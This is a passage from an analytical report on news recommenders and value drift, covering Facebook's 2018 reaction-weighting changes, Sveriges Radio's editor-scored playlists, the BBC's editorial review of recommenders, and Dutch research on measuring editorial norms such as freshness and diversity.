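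Political parties also complained. In April 2019, after a research trip to the European Union, Facebook staff reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning.

An outside check only partly supported the Polish account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined the parties' public posts for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) carried. Negative posts seemed to get wide attention more often after 2018. But the opposition party Civic Platform had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere. The anonymous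 party may have described its own posts accurately, but its estimate can't be generalized to Polish politics as a whole.

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Finding this required breaking reactions down by type of post, because a feed-wide total would have hidden it. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. With angry and love reactions worth five points each and likes worth one, anger contributed about 2.1 billion points, compared with 55 billion from love and 63 billion from likes.

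Even employees could struggle to explain an individual result. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal paper in which an employee laments the loss of a tool that had helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

### Corrections, adopted and refused

The staff focused much of their attention on reshares. One component of the ranking, "downstream MSI," raised a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rise because it was likely to cause arguments among people its author had never met. The table shows the main proposals about reshares and reactions and what happened to them.

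| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut every emoji reaction from 5 points to 4 | Adopted |
| April 2019 | Demote posts with disproportionately many angry reactions | Adopted, but its extent and effect are unclear |
| April 2019 | Reduce the spread of posts reshared beyond the author's friends and followers | Staff later reported using a similar measure in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
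| July to late 2019 | Give "angry," "wow" and "haha" less weight than other reactions | Rejected at the last minute |
| Spring 2020 | Remove downstream MSI for civic and health content | Adopted |
| April 2020 | Extend that removal much more widely | Zuckerberg declined to apply it broadly |
| 2020 | Cut every reaction to 1.5 points | Adopted |
| September 2020 | Cut "angry" to 0 and set "love" and "sad" at 2 | Adopted |
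| August 2021 | Give predicted comments and shares less weight for political content | Facebook expanded its tests |

The civic and health correction reduced the spread of false content in early tests, but it worked only where software recognized a post as civic or health-related. Facebook staff wrote in an internal announcement, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, that the civic classifier had poor coverage in many countries at risk of violence. They planned a month-long test there of three measures that did not depend on classifying each post: slowing down fast-moving reshares, demoting posts far down a reshare chain, and removing the downstream share prediction from all content. The test would cover 4% of users, with 1% as the control group. Similarly, if a newsroom corrects its recommender for "court reporting", the correction will miss any court reports in a minority language that its software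 fails to recognize.

Demotions could also fail because scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts reached a billion. Halving a billion-point score to demote a harmful post leaves 500 million points, which keeps the post at the top. One employee raised the "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

After Facebook set the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their level of activity stayed the same. The effect of the angry weight alone is uncertain because Facebook changed other signals at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. The new reaction weights would not have reversed the order of the two invented posts. With "angry" at 0, "love" at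 2 and everything else unchanged, the parking column still scores higher, by 1,010 to 510, because of its comments.

Whether all this counts as value drift depends on the date. In January 2018 Facebook's leaders decided on the points, but nothing in the disclosed accounts suggests that they decided to favor outrage, so the effect fits the definition. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, presented Zuckerberg with proposals to reduce false and divisive content. By her account, he was open to testing the wider removal of downstream MSI but wouldn't launch it if it reduced MSI too much. From then on, the person in charge knew about the side effect and had limited how much MSI he would give up to remove it, so what remained of the effect is better described as policy.

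### What the documents establish

The documents are good evidence of the point values, the internal warnings and many of the decisions, but weaker evidence of how much the 2018 change altered what people saw. Merrill and Oremus conclude that Facebook "systematically amped up" some of its worst content for three years, based on the extra weight given to reactions and the kinds of posts that attracted anger. The inference is reasonable, but neither fact shows how many more people saw such posts. Hagey and Horwitz go further, writing that Facebook often lacks the will or ability to fix its flaws. Stepanov's memo supports this for one proposal, though the memo is her summary of what Zuckerberg said.

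The famous five points for anger applied to all five emoji reactions, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected, and had done so since 2017, before the MSI launch. Techdirt, however, mistakenly described the 2018 cut as applying to anger alone. Facebook had been less than candid in 2017, when it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes."

The accounts also conflict on how the change affected the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that it declined after the change, as Facebook had predicted. Metz cites a 2019 research note by Facebook staff that credits MSI with increasing the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The two may have used different measures or periods. Either way, a loss of viewing time is not an established effect of the change.

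Mother Jones (2020) reported a more serious allegation from a former employee. According to this person, Facebook tested how the change would affect publishers before the launch, found that it would badly hurt some right-wing "junk sites", and had its engineers revise it to reduce the harm. The revised version did more harm to progressive-leaning outlets. Mother Jones is a progressive magazine with its own stake in the matter. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, suspected the reverse, that "healthy" was cover for suppressing conservative videos. A Facebook spokeswoman confirmed to Metz only that the company had tested the MSI scale three times before launch. If the former employee is right, the shift among publishers was partly deliberate.

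Facebook rejected the press's interpretation. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then its vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking" and argued that a company may decline a researcher's idea because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. That is true in general, but he did not discuss the MSI proposals or their drawbacks in the reply. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook promoted anger for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads beside angry content. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. Facebook's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking had unhealthy side effects on politics and news.

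### A fixed formula and a moving supply

Publishers could work out what the new feed rewarded without seeing the internal documents. In 2018, Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told them that posts people didn't react to or comment on could lose the most distribution (*Facebook Friends?*). The vendor SocialNewsDesk, in *Facebook’s News Feed Change and Your Newsroom*, advised newsrooms to find the posts with the most shares and comments and "do more of that," and noted that people share emotional stories more. Comments soon made up 11% of the engagement on top Facebook posts, up from about 3% in January 2016, according to figures from the tracking company NewsWhip in Nieman Lab (2018).

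The feedback loop runs through people outside the company. When the feed rewards a kind of post, producers make more of it, so the pool of candidate posts changes even if Facebook never changes the formula again. The Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts rose from 50% to 80%. If the feed always showed a negative post to twice as many people as a positive one, that shift would raise the negative share of what people saw from the party from 67% to 89%.

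The usual checks would not reveal the formula's part in this. The selection ratio for negative posts falls from 1.33 to 1.11 as its ceiling drops from 2 to 1.25, so an analyst might report that the feed had become more even-handed. Running a frozen copy of the formula on the new posts would also produce a feed that is 89% negative, which would suggest that the change came from the supply of posts.

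Detecting such a loop requires following the pool itself over time and finding out why producers changed. Facebook's staff did some of this by interviewing the parties. Another approach is to compare the same producers across platforms. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that Kevin Reuning and colleagues studied local American parties and found a 2018 change specific to Facebook. In the first half of 2019, local Republican posts got twice as many total shares as Democratic ones, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers considered the ranking change a possible cause but couldn't confirm it without access to the algorithm.

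Reducing a signal's weight in the ranking may not reverse the change in what publishers produce, at least not quickly. A year after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, the social media chief of Poland's far-right Confederation party said the party had not noticed much effect. It had already built its following on emotional posts, and comments and shares still counted toward ranking.

### Later evidence on engagement and division

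Later experiments support part of the staff's diagnosis. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combined simulations with tests on human participants. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalization, content that people with extreme views consumed became more popular, so people with more moderate views saw it and consumed more of it too. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. Provocateurs and influencers were more prominent in the engagement-ranked feed, while the accounts that lost prominence were mostly news organizations and other official accounts.

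The effect on readers' attitudes appears to be small. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to rerank, replace or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as a ranking that favored posts showing curiosity or compassion. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, and their knowledge of the news did not improve. Earlier experiments with Meta, Facebook's parent company, found no effect on polarization, even when the company switched feeds to chronological order during the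 2020 election.

In these field experiments, a few thousand people got a different feed while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else's, so none of them tests how a ranking change affects users by changing what publishers produce. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more, partly because it would change creators' incentives. That seems plausible, and the 2018 episode is some evidence for it, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

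### Meta turns away from news, and back

The August 2021 tests were part of Meta's broader effort to show people less political content after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) traced the effort's effect on 40 American news organizations, using 5.2 million posts and 7.9 billion reactions. Reactions to the organizations' posts fell by an average of 78% between 2021 and 2024, a far larger change than the one in 2018.

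The researchers had to rule out explanations other than the ranking. The news organizations were posting more, so a shrinking supply of posts could not explain the fall. Reactions to 21 comparison pages unrelated to news, including Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78%, so users had not stopped reacting in general. Other data showed no decline in Facebook's user base or in overall news consumption. Reactions are an indirect measure of what people see, because someone can read a post without reacting to it, but together these checks make a strong case that the ranking was responsible.

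Meta also blocked news in Canada in 2023 and removed Facebook's News tab in 2024. In January 2025, after Trump's election victory, it stopped deprioritizing civic content. Reactions to news recovered somewhat, especially for low-quality outlets, which the earlier policy had suppressed the most. The researchers' data end on February 13, 2025, only weeks after this reversal, so they don't show how Meta ranks news in late 2026. To find out whether the ranking caused a new fall in its own reactions, a publisher could start with the same comparison and check whether the shops and sports leagues have lost reactions too.

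## Two public broadcasters that wrote their values into a system: Sveriges Radio and the BBC

Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, ranks news by its editors' judgment of each story before it reaches listeners, whereas Facebook's points counted what users did after they saw a post. The BBC's recommenders, like most, learn from what people open, but editors inspect the results. Both broadcasters have a legal duty to serve the whole public and had to define that duty in enough detail for software to act on it.

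### From an editor's ratings to a playlist

Reporters at Sveriges Radio file each story as an audio clip, typically one to two minutes long, that makes sense without a presenter's introduction. An editor rates the clip on three scales, which Olle Zachrison, then the broadcaster's head of digital news development, described in autumn 2020.

| Rating | What the editor decides |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | Whether the story is extraordinary (it dominates the day), large (an exclusive or an event that concerns many people), standard or light |
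| Public service values, or "SR values" | How far the story covers neglected places or communities, carries the voices of people affected, comes from the scene, conveys strong emotion, tells its story well in sound, or grew out of contact with listeners |
| Life span | Whether the story will date quickly (traffic, sports), normally, or slowly (an investigation) |

The software turns the ratings into a score, which starts falling as soon as the clip goes out. In Zachrison's example, a significant story with high SR values starts at 25 points, enough to lead the list on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a fresh story with average ratings will overtake it. Suppose the average story starts at 18 and every score falls by 4 points an hour. After two hours, the leading story will have 17 points, one fewer than a new average story.

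With these invented numbers, the better story's seven extra points keep it at the top for an hour and three-quarters. If an engineer made scores fall by seven points an hour, it would stay there for only one hour. How fast scores fall therefore determines how much public service counts against freshness, and somebody could change that rate without changing the values on the editor's form.

Editors keep control mainly through the ratings. Zachrison told the Hamburg Media School that editors who dislike the order can revise a story's ratings and refresh the list. He mentions good reasons to do this, such as a story turning out to be bigger than it first seemed. But an editor who just wants a clip higher up can also call it "large." The rating then reflects where the editor wanted the clip, which may differ from how important the editor thought it was. To tell the two apart later, the broadcaster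 would have to keep the original rating and log the time and reason for each revision.

Managers wanted the system to save editors time. Sveriges Radio had about 40 news playlists and websites, 26 of them for local stations, and its editors spent many hours moving stories up and down. The local newsrooms began handing that job to the algorithm in September 2020, with the national list to follow later. Managers also wanted the order to depend less on who was at the desk. Zachrison told the Hamburg Media School that 26 stations could not have completely different ideas of what makes a story really important. Local desks still rate the stories because they know their own audiences, which should limit any bias towards the big cities. However, desks in Gotland and Gothenburg may mean different things by "large," even though they use the same labels.

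### How distinctiveness became a score

Sveriges Radio has a duty to be distinct from other media. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on ethnographic fieldwork there between 2018 and 2023, describes how the broadcaster translated this duty into traits that editors could recognize in a clip and record as data. The duty alone was too general to use for ranking. The traits favored news that sounded as if it came from a particular place, with the reporter present. Editors' ratings of these traits counted toward a clip's score, so its distinctiveness was now measured in points.

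Reporters responded by spending less time at their desks and experimenting more with sound. Zachrison had said proudly in 2020 that the system was getting reporters out of the office. He had an interest in saying so because he promoted the system, but the later fieldwork makes his claim credible.

Torbjörn Rolandsson's 2023 dissertation covers the same years and is less flattering. Managers used the idea of a distracted online listener to encourage clips that were shorter, came to the point sooner and had more appealing background sounds. Rolandsson argues that this often blurred the line between public service and commercial news work. But he also found that most commercial media automate their news with data about what audiences do, while Sveriges Radio uses its editors' classifications.

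The list of SR values shows how the measured part of a value can displace the rest. One reporter might visit a flooded village and interview a shopkeeper in tears, while another spends a month reading contracts and discovers that the county overpaid for its flood barriers. The village clip could meet four or five of the six criteria and the contracts clip perhaps none, even if no commercial rival would have paid for that month of reading. The investigation can make up for this with a high rating for magnitude and a long life span. Its reporter can also raise its SR values by going to the river and recording a resident, which may or may not improve the story.

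None of the criteria covers accuracy or impartiality, although Swedish law requires both, as State Media Monitor's *Sveriges Radio* notes. The omission is defensible, since every clip should meet both standards, and a standard that all clips meet can't help rank them. But a manager who follows only the scores would not notice a decline in accuracy.

Managers wanted reporters out in the community, so that change was policy. If desk-based investigations declined without any manager deciding they should, that would be drift. Showing it would require a count of investigations before and after the system was introduced, as well as the scores.

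### Scores as data about the staff

The project's official purpose was to automate the sorting of news. Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby (2022), in *Managing Public Service*, observed the project and interviewed managers, and found that it also produced data about the newsrooms. Managers saw this data as a kind of capital that they could use to learn how the organization worked, audit its activities more easily and standardize how journalists valued news. They had not planned these uses. By the autumn of 2020, however, Zachrison listed a common rating system among the project's key objectives, so at least the standardizing had become official.

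The 2026 article concludes that the system affected the organization less through the sorting itself than through the labels, which gave certain kinds of work more prestige, and the resulting data, which let managers audit the newsrooms continuously and intervene. Much of Sveriges Radio's policy was on a form, and managers could follow how well the output matched it, whereas the reporters in Breed's study had to learn policy from what the editor struck out.

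Other news organizations also use data in these ways. *Datafied news work* (Kammer, Kristensen and Petrucci, 2025) reviewed Nordic research and found that news organizations consistently regard data as a resource, though they differ on when and how it is useful. Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news* describes Carina Tenor's doctoral thesis on metrics in the Swedish news industry. Tenor compares the use of these metrics to the measurement-based management that reached health care and schools in the 1990s. Journalists, like nurses and teachers, have professional ideals that measurable data doesn't always reflect.

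At Sveriges Radio, the desk that produces a story also rates it, so newsrooms have a reason to score generously once managers judge them by their scores. In the first months, though, Zachrison complained instead that local desks rated most items "standard" and wouldn't use the whole scale. This also weakens the system. If 80% of clips have the same starting score and life span, two clips picked at random will match at least 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and only publication time will separate the matching clips. The playlist will then be close to chronological regardless of the values on the form.

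### Checking the scores for drift

White's wire editor had to save his rejected dispatches in a box. Sveriges Radio's editors create a comparable record in their normal work by rating every clip, about 360 a day according to the Reuters Institute's *How Swedish Radio balances AI and journalism without falling for hype*. Managers can therefore compare months and stations without relying on anyone's memory. Because the record includes only clips that reporters filed, it can't show which story ideas nobody pursued.

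Suppose "large" stories rise from 10% to 20% of one station's clips in a year. Either the news was bigger or the editors' standard has loosened. To find out which, the station could have its current editors rate 100 of last year's clips without seeing the old ratings. Running a frozen copy of the software wouldn't settle this, because the ratings come from people. If 14 clips move up to "large" and 2 move down, the standard has probably loosened, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 240 tries. The editors would need a note on what else was in the news that day and whether Sveriges Radio had the story first, because their checklist asks about that. Sending the same 100 clips to several stations would show whether they use the scale the same way.

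Inflated scores do little harm within one station's list. If scores fall by a fixed number of points an hour, adding three points to every clip leaves the order unchanged. Inflation matters once stations compete for places on a shared list. At the hypothetical rate of 4 points an hour, a station that adds three points to every clip makes its clips rank as if they were 45 minutes newer, which gives other stations a reason to do the same.

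Changes in the organization can also be mistaken for changes in editorial judgment. State Media Monitor reports that the local station in Södertälje closed in 2024 and its reporting moved to Stockholm, so Stockholm's scores before and after that year describe different newsrooms. A savings program had cut Sveriges Radio's annual costs by about 226 million kronor by the end of 2025. If fewer reporters can leave the office as a result, ratings for SR values will fall even if every editor applies the same standard as before.

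The Reuters Institute interview, from around 2024, is the latest clear public confirmation that Sveriges Radio still used editors' scores to order the news. By then it also had a separate recommendation engine, built with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024), Zachrison said this tool gave editors suggestions but that AI should not directly influence their decisions.

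In 2025 the broadcaster added an AI news search, also developed with the EBU, that answers questions by summarizing the broadcaster's own journalism. In 2020 Zachrison had imagined a voice assistant that would pick clips partly by the editors' ratings. State Media Monitor's September 2026 profile covers the search and the AI policy, which requires the responsible publisher to approve AI material for audiences, but it doesn't mention the ratings. If the search ignores them, a clip that editors marked "extraordinary" has no advantage in the search, and the written values will apply to less of the output as more people use it.

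### Three professions at the BBC

The BBC publishes thousands of items a day, and its Royal Charter requires output that is impartial, high-quality and distinctive. By 2023, its recommender team had not found a formula that captured those values, so it had no quantity it could tell the software to maximize. Three groups of staff worked on the problem, each with its own idea of a good recommendation.

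Data scientists first shortlisted algorithms, largely for accuracy and coverage (how much of the catalog the software ever recommends). One of their accuracy measures, normalized discounted cumulative gain, is higher when items the user wanted are near the top of the list. In its common form, each wanted item scores 1/log₂(position + 1), which is 1 in first place and 0.5 in third, and the total is divided by the best possible score. The calculation doesn't include public value, so if a user opens both a football clip and an explanation of the national budget, each scores the same at the same position.

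Product managers asked whether people would choose the service over other ways to spend their time. In live systems they measured this by click-through rate, the share of displayed recommendations that people open. They knew that this rate covers only a single visit and can reward showing people what they already know they want. Measuring whether people return would be better, though still incomplete. The managers also had no good solution to the problem of having to serve everyone in the UK, while a commercial rival can choose an audience that is easier to please.

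Editors were responsible for legal safety, accuracy, impartiality and the breadth of what the BBC offered. They had already checked the individual items, but software can combine acceptable items in unacceptable ways. For example, an old article about a man's convictions might have been lawful when it appeared, but it could prejudice the jury if the software recommends it beside a report on his current trial.

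The three groups turned these concerns into a procedure. Editors first examined the available content and its labels, then listed items likely to cause trouble, such as political, legal or distressing stories. Data scientists ran a prototype on sample content, and editors graded each recommendation on a purpose-built scale and added comments. The data scientists adjusted the algorithm or wrote rules that blocked, promoted or demoted certain content. They repeated this until the grades reached a threshold. The recommender then had to stay above a quality standard for a set number of consecutive weeks before the public saw it. Editors and data scientists kept logs of editorial problems and the rules that dealt with them, and automated tests checked that the software applied the rules correctly.

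Some concerns translated well into arithmetic. To keep one recommender from favoring whatever was already popular, the team used inverse propensity scoring, which gives a click more weight when the user was unlikely to see the item. In a simple version, a click on a program shown to 1 user in 100 counts ten times as much as a click on one shown to 1 in 10. This weakens the feedback loop between exposure and clicks.

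Impartiality was much harder to build into the system, because it concerns a body of coverage, while the assessment tool had editors grade recommendations individually. If a recommender gradually replaced half of its political analysis with celebrity interviews, every item could still earn a good grade. Editors also considered breadth, but the team had no established metrics for it that the software could optimize. Blocking rules were crude, since a rule that keeps an item out of one unsuitable place may also remove it from suitable ones. The BBC also could not explain to users how it had computed their recommendations.

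The BBC applied its most demanding editorial checks before launch, when a new system has had little time to drift. Afterwards it judged success by click-through rate, which could rise even as political analysis disappeared from the recommendations. Editors could check for drift with the list of difficult items, grading scale and logs they already had. Every month, they could run the list through the live system, grade the results, and look up any change in the logs. They would also need to count topics across many users' recommendations, because grading items individually would miss a change in the mix of topics.

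More recent research concerns video rather than news. Iordache et al. (2025) interviewed 16 representatives of the BBC and the Flemish broadcaster VRT, which had both publicly committed to developing public service algorithms for their video services. It is not publicly clear whether the BBC has since replaced click-through rate as its main live measure.

### Newspapers that kept the top of the page

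Scandinavian newspapers mostly avoided having to translate all their values by limiting what they used the software for. *Recommended for you* (Møller, 2022) draws on interviews with all 19 national dailies in the region. Most used a recommender, but only to a limited extent, because they wanted readers to share the same news and were reluctant to give up control. Some kept parts of the website for editors, while others built editorial control into the software.

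For *Designing What's News*, Schjøtt Hansen and Hartley (2021) followed a large regional publisher in Denmark from May 2019 to September 2020 as it developed a recommender. Its editors already gave each article a number from 1 to 6, with 1 for a top position. The new software recommended what readers with similar habits had read. This worried the editors once they thought about their everyday work, because each reader would see a different page. The chief editor asked how they would relate to the news flow "if we cannot see what anyone is seeing."

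The team then tried to put the editors' values back in, starting with timeliness. An editor proposed that journalists set a lifespan for each article. A data scientist asked whether they would exaggerate it to get more views for their own work, and suggested using reader traffic instead. The editor objected that people might keep reading about a traffic jam after it had cleared. The staff foresaw the risk of inflated scores before anyone had gamed the system.

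For local news, the editor suggested a filter that would make 50% of each reader's content local. Such a rule is easy to monitor, but it checks only the amount of local content. A page with ten local football reports and ten national stories passes, even if it no longer has any coverage of the town council. The editor also judged test results partly by whether the recommendations matched the categories a reader had read most. That check would miss drift that had already changed what people read, because the recommendations would match their new habits.

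The chief editor wanted people to keep choosing the top stories so that important news would reach everyone. Another editor said the software would not recognize the importance of, for example, an incident at one school that mattered to schools across the region. When the pandemic came, the editors said they would have to turn the algorithm off in such a situation. Having editors choose the top stories also gives the publisher a current baseline, since it can compare the topics they choose with those the software chooses from the same day's articles. The baseline is imperfect because top stories differ from the rest of a page even when people choose both.

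*Bridging the Tech-Editorial Gap* (2023) also found cooperation difficult at two Scandinavian news organizations, where developers' focus on performance clashed with journalists' norms and delayed the software. Steering groups and staff who understood both sides helped, but journalists and data scientists had no ongoing collaboration. If the two groups meet only while designing a system, an editor who later notices something odd may have nobody to ask.

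### Whether written values bind anyone

A broadcaster can publish a statement of values and still rank content by clicks. Nordisk Film & TV Fond's *The Nordic algorithm*, on the Swedish and Danish public broadcasters SVT and DR, reports an ambition to "build bridges" between people where TikTok and YouTube isolate them. That aim is worthy, but it leaves open what the software should do when a bridge-building program gets fewer viewers. *Balancing Needs and Values* (van Es and Nguyen, 2026) found that Dutch news organizations tended to prioritize technical aspects that suited immediate business goals, for practical reasons rather than out of bad intent. The BBC's reliance on click-through rate, which its staff openly acknowledged, fits this pattern.

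*Between personal and public interest* is more hopeful. It suggests that recommenders can serve the public if editors help design them and the software nudges people towards varied content, and it stresses transparency as a way to tell a nudge from manipulation. Sveriges Radio offers some support for involving editors, because their ratings directly affect the order of items. The objection is therefore weaker there than at the BBC, where the values could delay a launch but did not determine how success was measured afterwards.

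A value constrains an organization only if it sometimes changes the outcome. Sveriges Radio could test this by rebuilding a month of playlists with every clip's SR values set to the same level. If hardly any clips changed position, the values would have little direct effect on what listeners hear. The BBC could count the launches that its editors' grades delayed and the live recommenders it changed even though this reduced clicks. The playlist test would still miss the most important effect, according to the 2026 article, because a reporter who goes to the village to earn a better rating changes the news before the software ranks it.

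## Dutch newspaper research: measuring a recommender against editorial norms

Researchers in the Netherlands have written several formulas for editorial values, whereas the BBC had none for its own. In 2019 the business newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* (FD) tested four simple measures on its website. A group centered on the University of Amsterdam then derived more ambitious ones from theories of democracy. All of these measures describe a recommender at one moment, so a newsroom has to add a few steps to detect change with them.

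### Four values at a business newspaper

The FD published about 70 articles a day. Its recommender estimated how likely each logged-in reader was to click on each article from the past week, using about 60 features such as the article's author, its tags and the reader's habits. Every night the newspaper trained a new model on the previous seven days of clicks, so the system changed daily without anyone editing the code.

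In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, who worked for the FD's publisher, describe two studies with more than 1,200 readers. In the first, they followed 115 readers for a month and compared each reader's top five recommendations with the five articles that editors highlighted for everyone.

| Value | Measure | Editors' five | Recommender's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Average difference between the articles' sections, from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
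| Dynamism | Share of the list that is new after a change | 32% | 42% |
| Serendipity | Distance from what the reader read in the past week | More surprising in authors and tags | More surprising in wording |
| Coverage | Share of the day's articles that appear in the list | 30% | 12% for one reader, 77% for all readers together |

The recommender's apparent lead on diversity and dynamism depends on how each is measured. If diversity means different authors rather than different sections, the editors scored higher, 0.93 to 0.87. The recommender's 42% for dynamism counts every change to a reader's list. Counting only changes at the moments when editors updated their page gives 16%, half the editors' own figure. A newsroom that picks its measure after seeing the results can therefore reach almost any conclusion it wants.

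The test readers' clicks also became more varied after the recommender arrived, and the share of articles that at least one of them opened rose from 76% in July to 82% in August. Lu and colleagues credit the recommender, but every test reader had it in August, so a change in the news could also explain the rise.

### Re-ranking for fresh news

For the second study, the FD's journalists, developers and data scientists looked for values that were both important and feasible to build into the recommender. They passed over diversity and coverage partly because measuring them would have required comparing many articles or readers at once, which would have slowed the page down. They chose freshness and surprise, but tested only freshness because it carried the least risk.

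The new score for an article was λS + (1 − λ)Dyn, where S is the model's confidence that this reader will click, Dyn is the article's freshness, and λ, set to 0.5, balances the two. Freshness was 1 − 1/(1 + log(1 + h)), where h is the number of hours between the start of the test and the article's publication. With natural logarithms, an article published 24 hours into the test gets a freshness of 0.763, and one published at 48 hours gets 0.796. The older article ranks higher only if its S is at least 0.033 higher.

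Because this formula counts from a fixed date, the advantage of being a day newer shrinks as the test goes on. Between the ninth and tenth days, it is only 0.0025, a thirteenth of what it was at first. If the newspaper had kept using the formula for a year, the preference for today's news over yesterday's would have almost disappeared without anyone changing the code. Measuring each article's age from the present would prevent this value drift.

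In late 2019 the FD randomly assigned 1,108 readers to the old ranking or the new one for about ten days. The new lists were fresher (0.980 against 0.946 on the dynamism scale) and slightly more diverse. The researchers measured accuracy with normalized discounted cumulative gain, as the BBC did, and found no significant difference in any of the three places where recommendations appeared. Their conclusion that the newspaper gained freshness "without loss of accuracy" goes a little too far, because a short test can miss a small loss, and the score fell by about 5% on the page devoted to recommendations. The dynamism figures describe the lists people saw rather than the articles they opened, so they don't support the researchers' claim that they steered people towards more dynamic reading.

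The participants were loyal readers who had volunteered, and the FD was running other tests on its front page at the same time. In their review of news recommenders, Bauer and colleagues treat the result as a challenge to the common assumption that editorial values reduce accuracy. That is fair for freshness, but readers of business news presumably want fresh articles anyway, so the result provides little evidence about values that conflict with their habits.

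### Later tests in Norway and Denmark

The Norwegian newspaper VG lets editors build most of its front page and software fill some of the places for paywalled articles. *Empowering Editors*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, compared the editors' choices with the software's, using data from June 2023 on 272 such articles and more than 50,000 readers. The topic mix was nearly the same, but the editors concentrated on a few popular articles while the software spread its choices more widely. The comparison is imperfect because the software could not pick articles that editors had already taken. The software also ranked articles by how likely they were to make someone subscribe, so a similar topic mix doesn't mean that it used the editors' criteria.

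Vrijenhoek (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, reports that personalization at the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet raised click-through rates by 80%. During the 2022 Danish election, researchers compared readers who got personalized recommendations with readers who got the editors' front page. The personalized group read more soft news and, to a lesser extent, saw more about right-wing parties. The researchers called the effect "significant but small" and found it hard to attribute to the recommender's logic.

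Ekstra Bladet also supplied the data for a 2024 competition to build the best recommender. The top entries predicted clicks about equally well, but news made up 42% of the recommendations from one entry and 4% of those from another. A newspaper that switched from the first to the second would recommend about 90% less news, with roughly the same accuracy.

### Four theories of democracy and five norms

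Measures such as the FD's average difference between articles work equally well for music or films. A list with a recipe, a football report and a horoscope would score high on that measure. In *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues wanted measures that reflect the purpose of news. They started from four theories of democracy that the legal scholar Natali Helberger had applied to recommenders.

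In the liberal theory, people know best what they need, so a recommender should follow their interests, even if that means recommending cat videos. In the participatory theory, citizens should take an active part in public life. A recommender should therefore show them all the same important topics, each at a suitable level of difficulty, and present the main views in proportion to their weight in society. Deliberative theorists want people to reach decisions by weighing opposing arguments, so a recommender should give every view equal room and keep the tone calm. Critical theorists object that calm debate can hide inequality, so they would make room for marginalized people and for anger.

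From these theories, the researchers derived five norms:

- Calibration is how closely the recommendations match a reader's past reading, in topic and in difficulty.
- Fragmentation is how far different readers get different news events.
- Activation is how emotional the recommended articles are, on the assumption that emotion moves people to act.
- Representation is the balance of viewpoints, whoever expresses them.
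- Alternative voices is the presence of people from minority or marginalized groups, whatever they say.

The table gives the desired values from the extended version of the later paper *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024). For calibration, "low" means little divergence from the reader's habits. A dash means the theory sets no value.

| Norm | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
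|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

"Reflective" means common views get more room, and "inverse" means rare ones do. No recommender can satisfy all four columns, so each news organization has to choose among them. The targets in the table are also not fully settled, since in 2020 the researchers wanted low fragmentation from a critical recommender too, but the 2024 table leaves that cell empty.

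### The RADio formula

The 2020 measures were awkward to use together because their ranges differed, with activation running from −1 to 1 and calibration from 0 to infinity. Most of the measures also ignored the order of the recommendations. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a single calculation that compares two distributions.

Call a category x, for example public affairs. P(x) is its share of the comparison set, which may be the articles available that day, the reader's history or another reader's recommendations. Q(x) is its share of the recommendations. Since people look mostly at the top of a list, the item at rank r gets a weight of 1/r, and an asterisk marks a share weighted in this way:

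Q\*(x) = (sum of 1/r for the items in category x) ÷ (sum of 1/r for all items)

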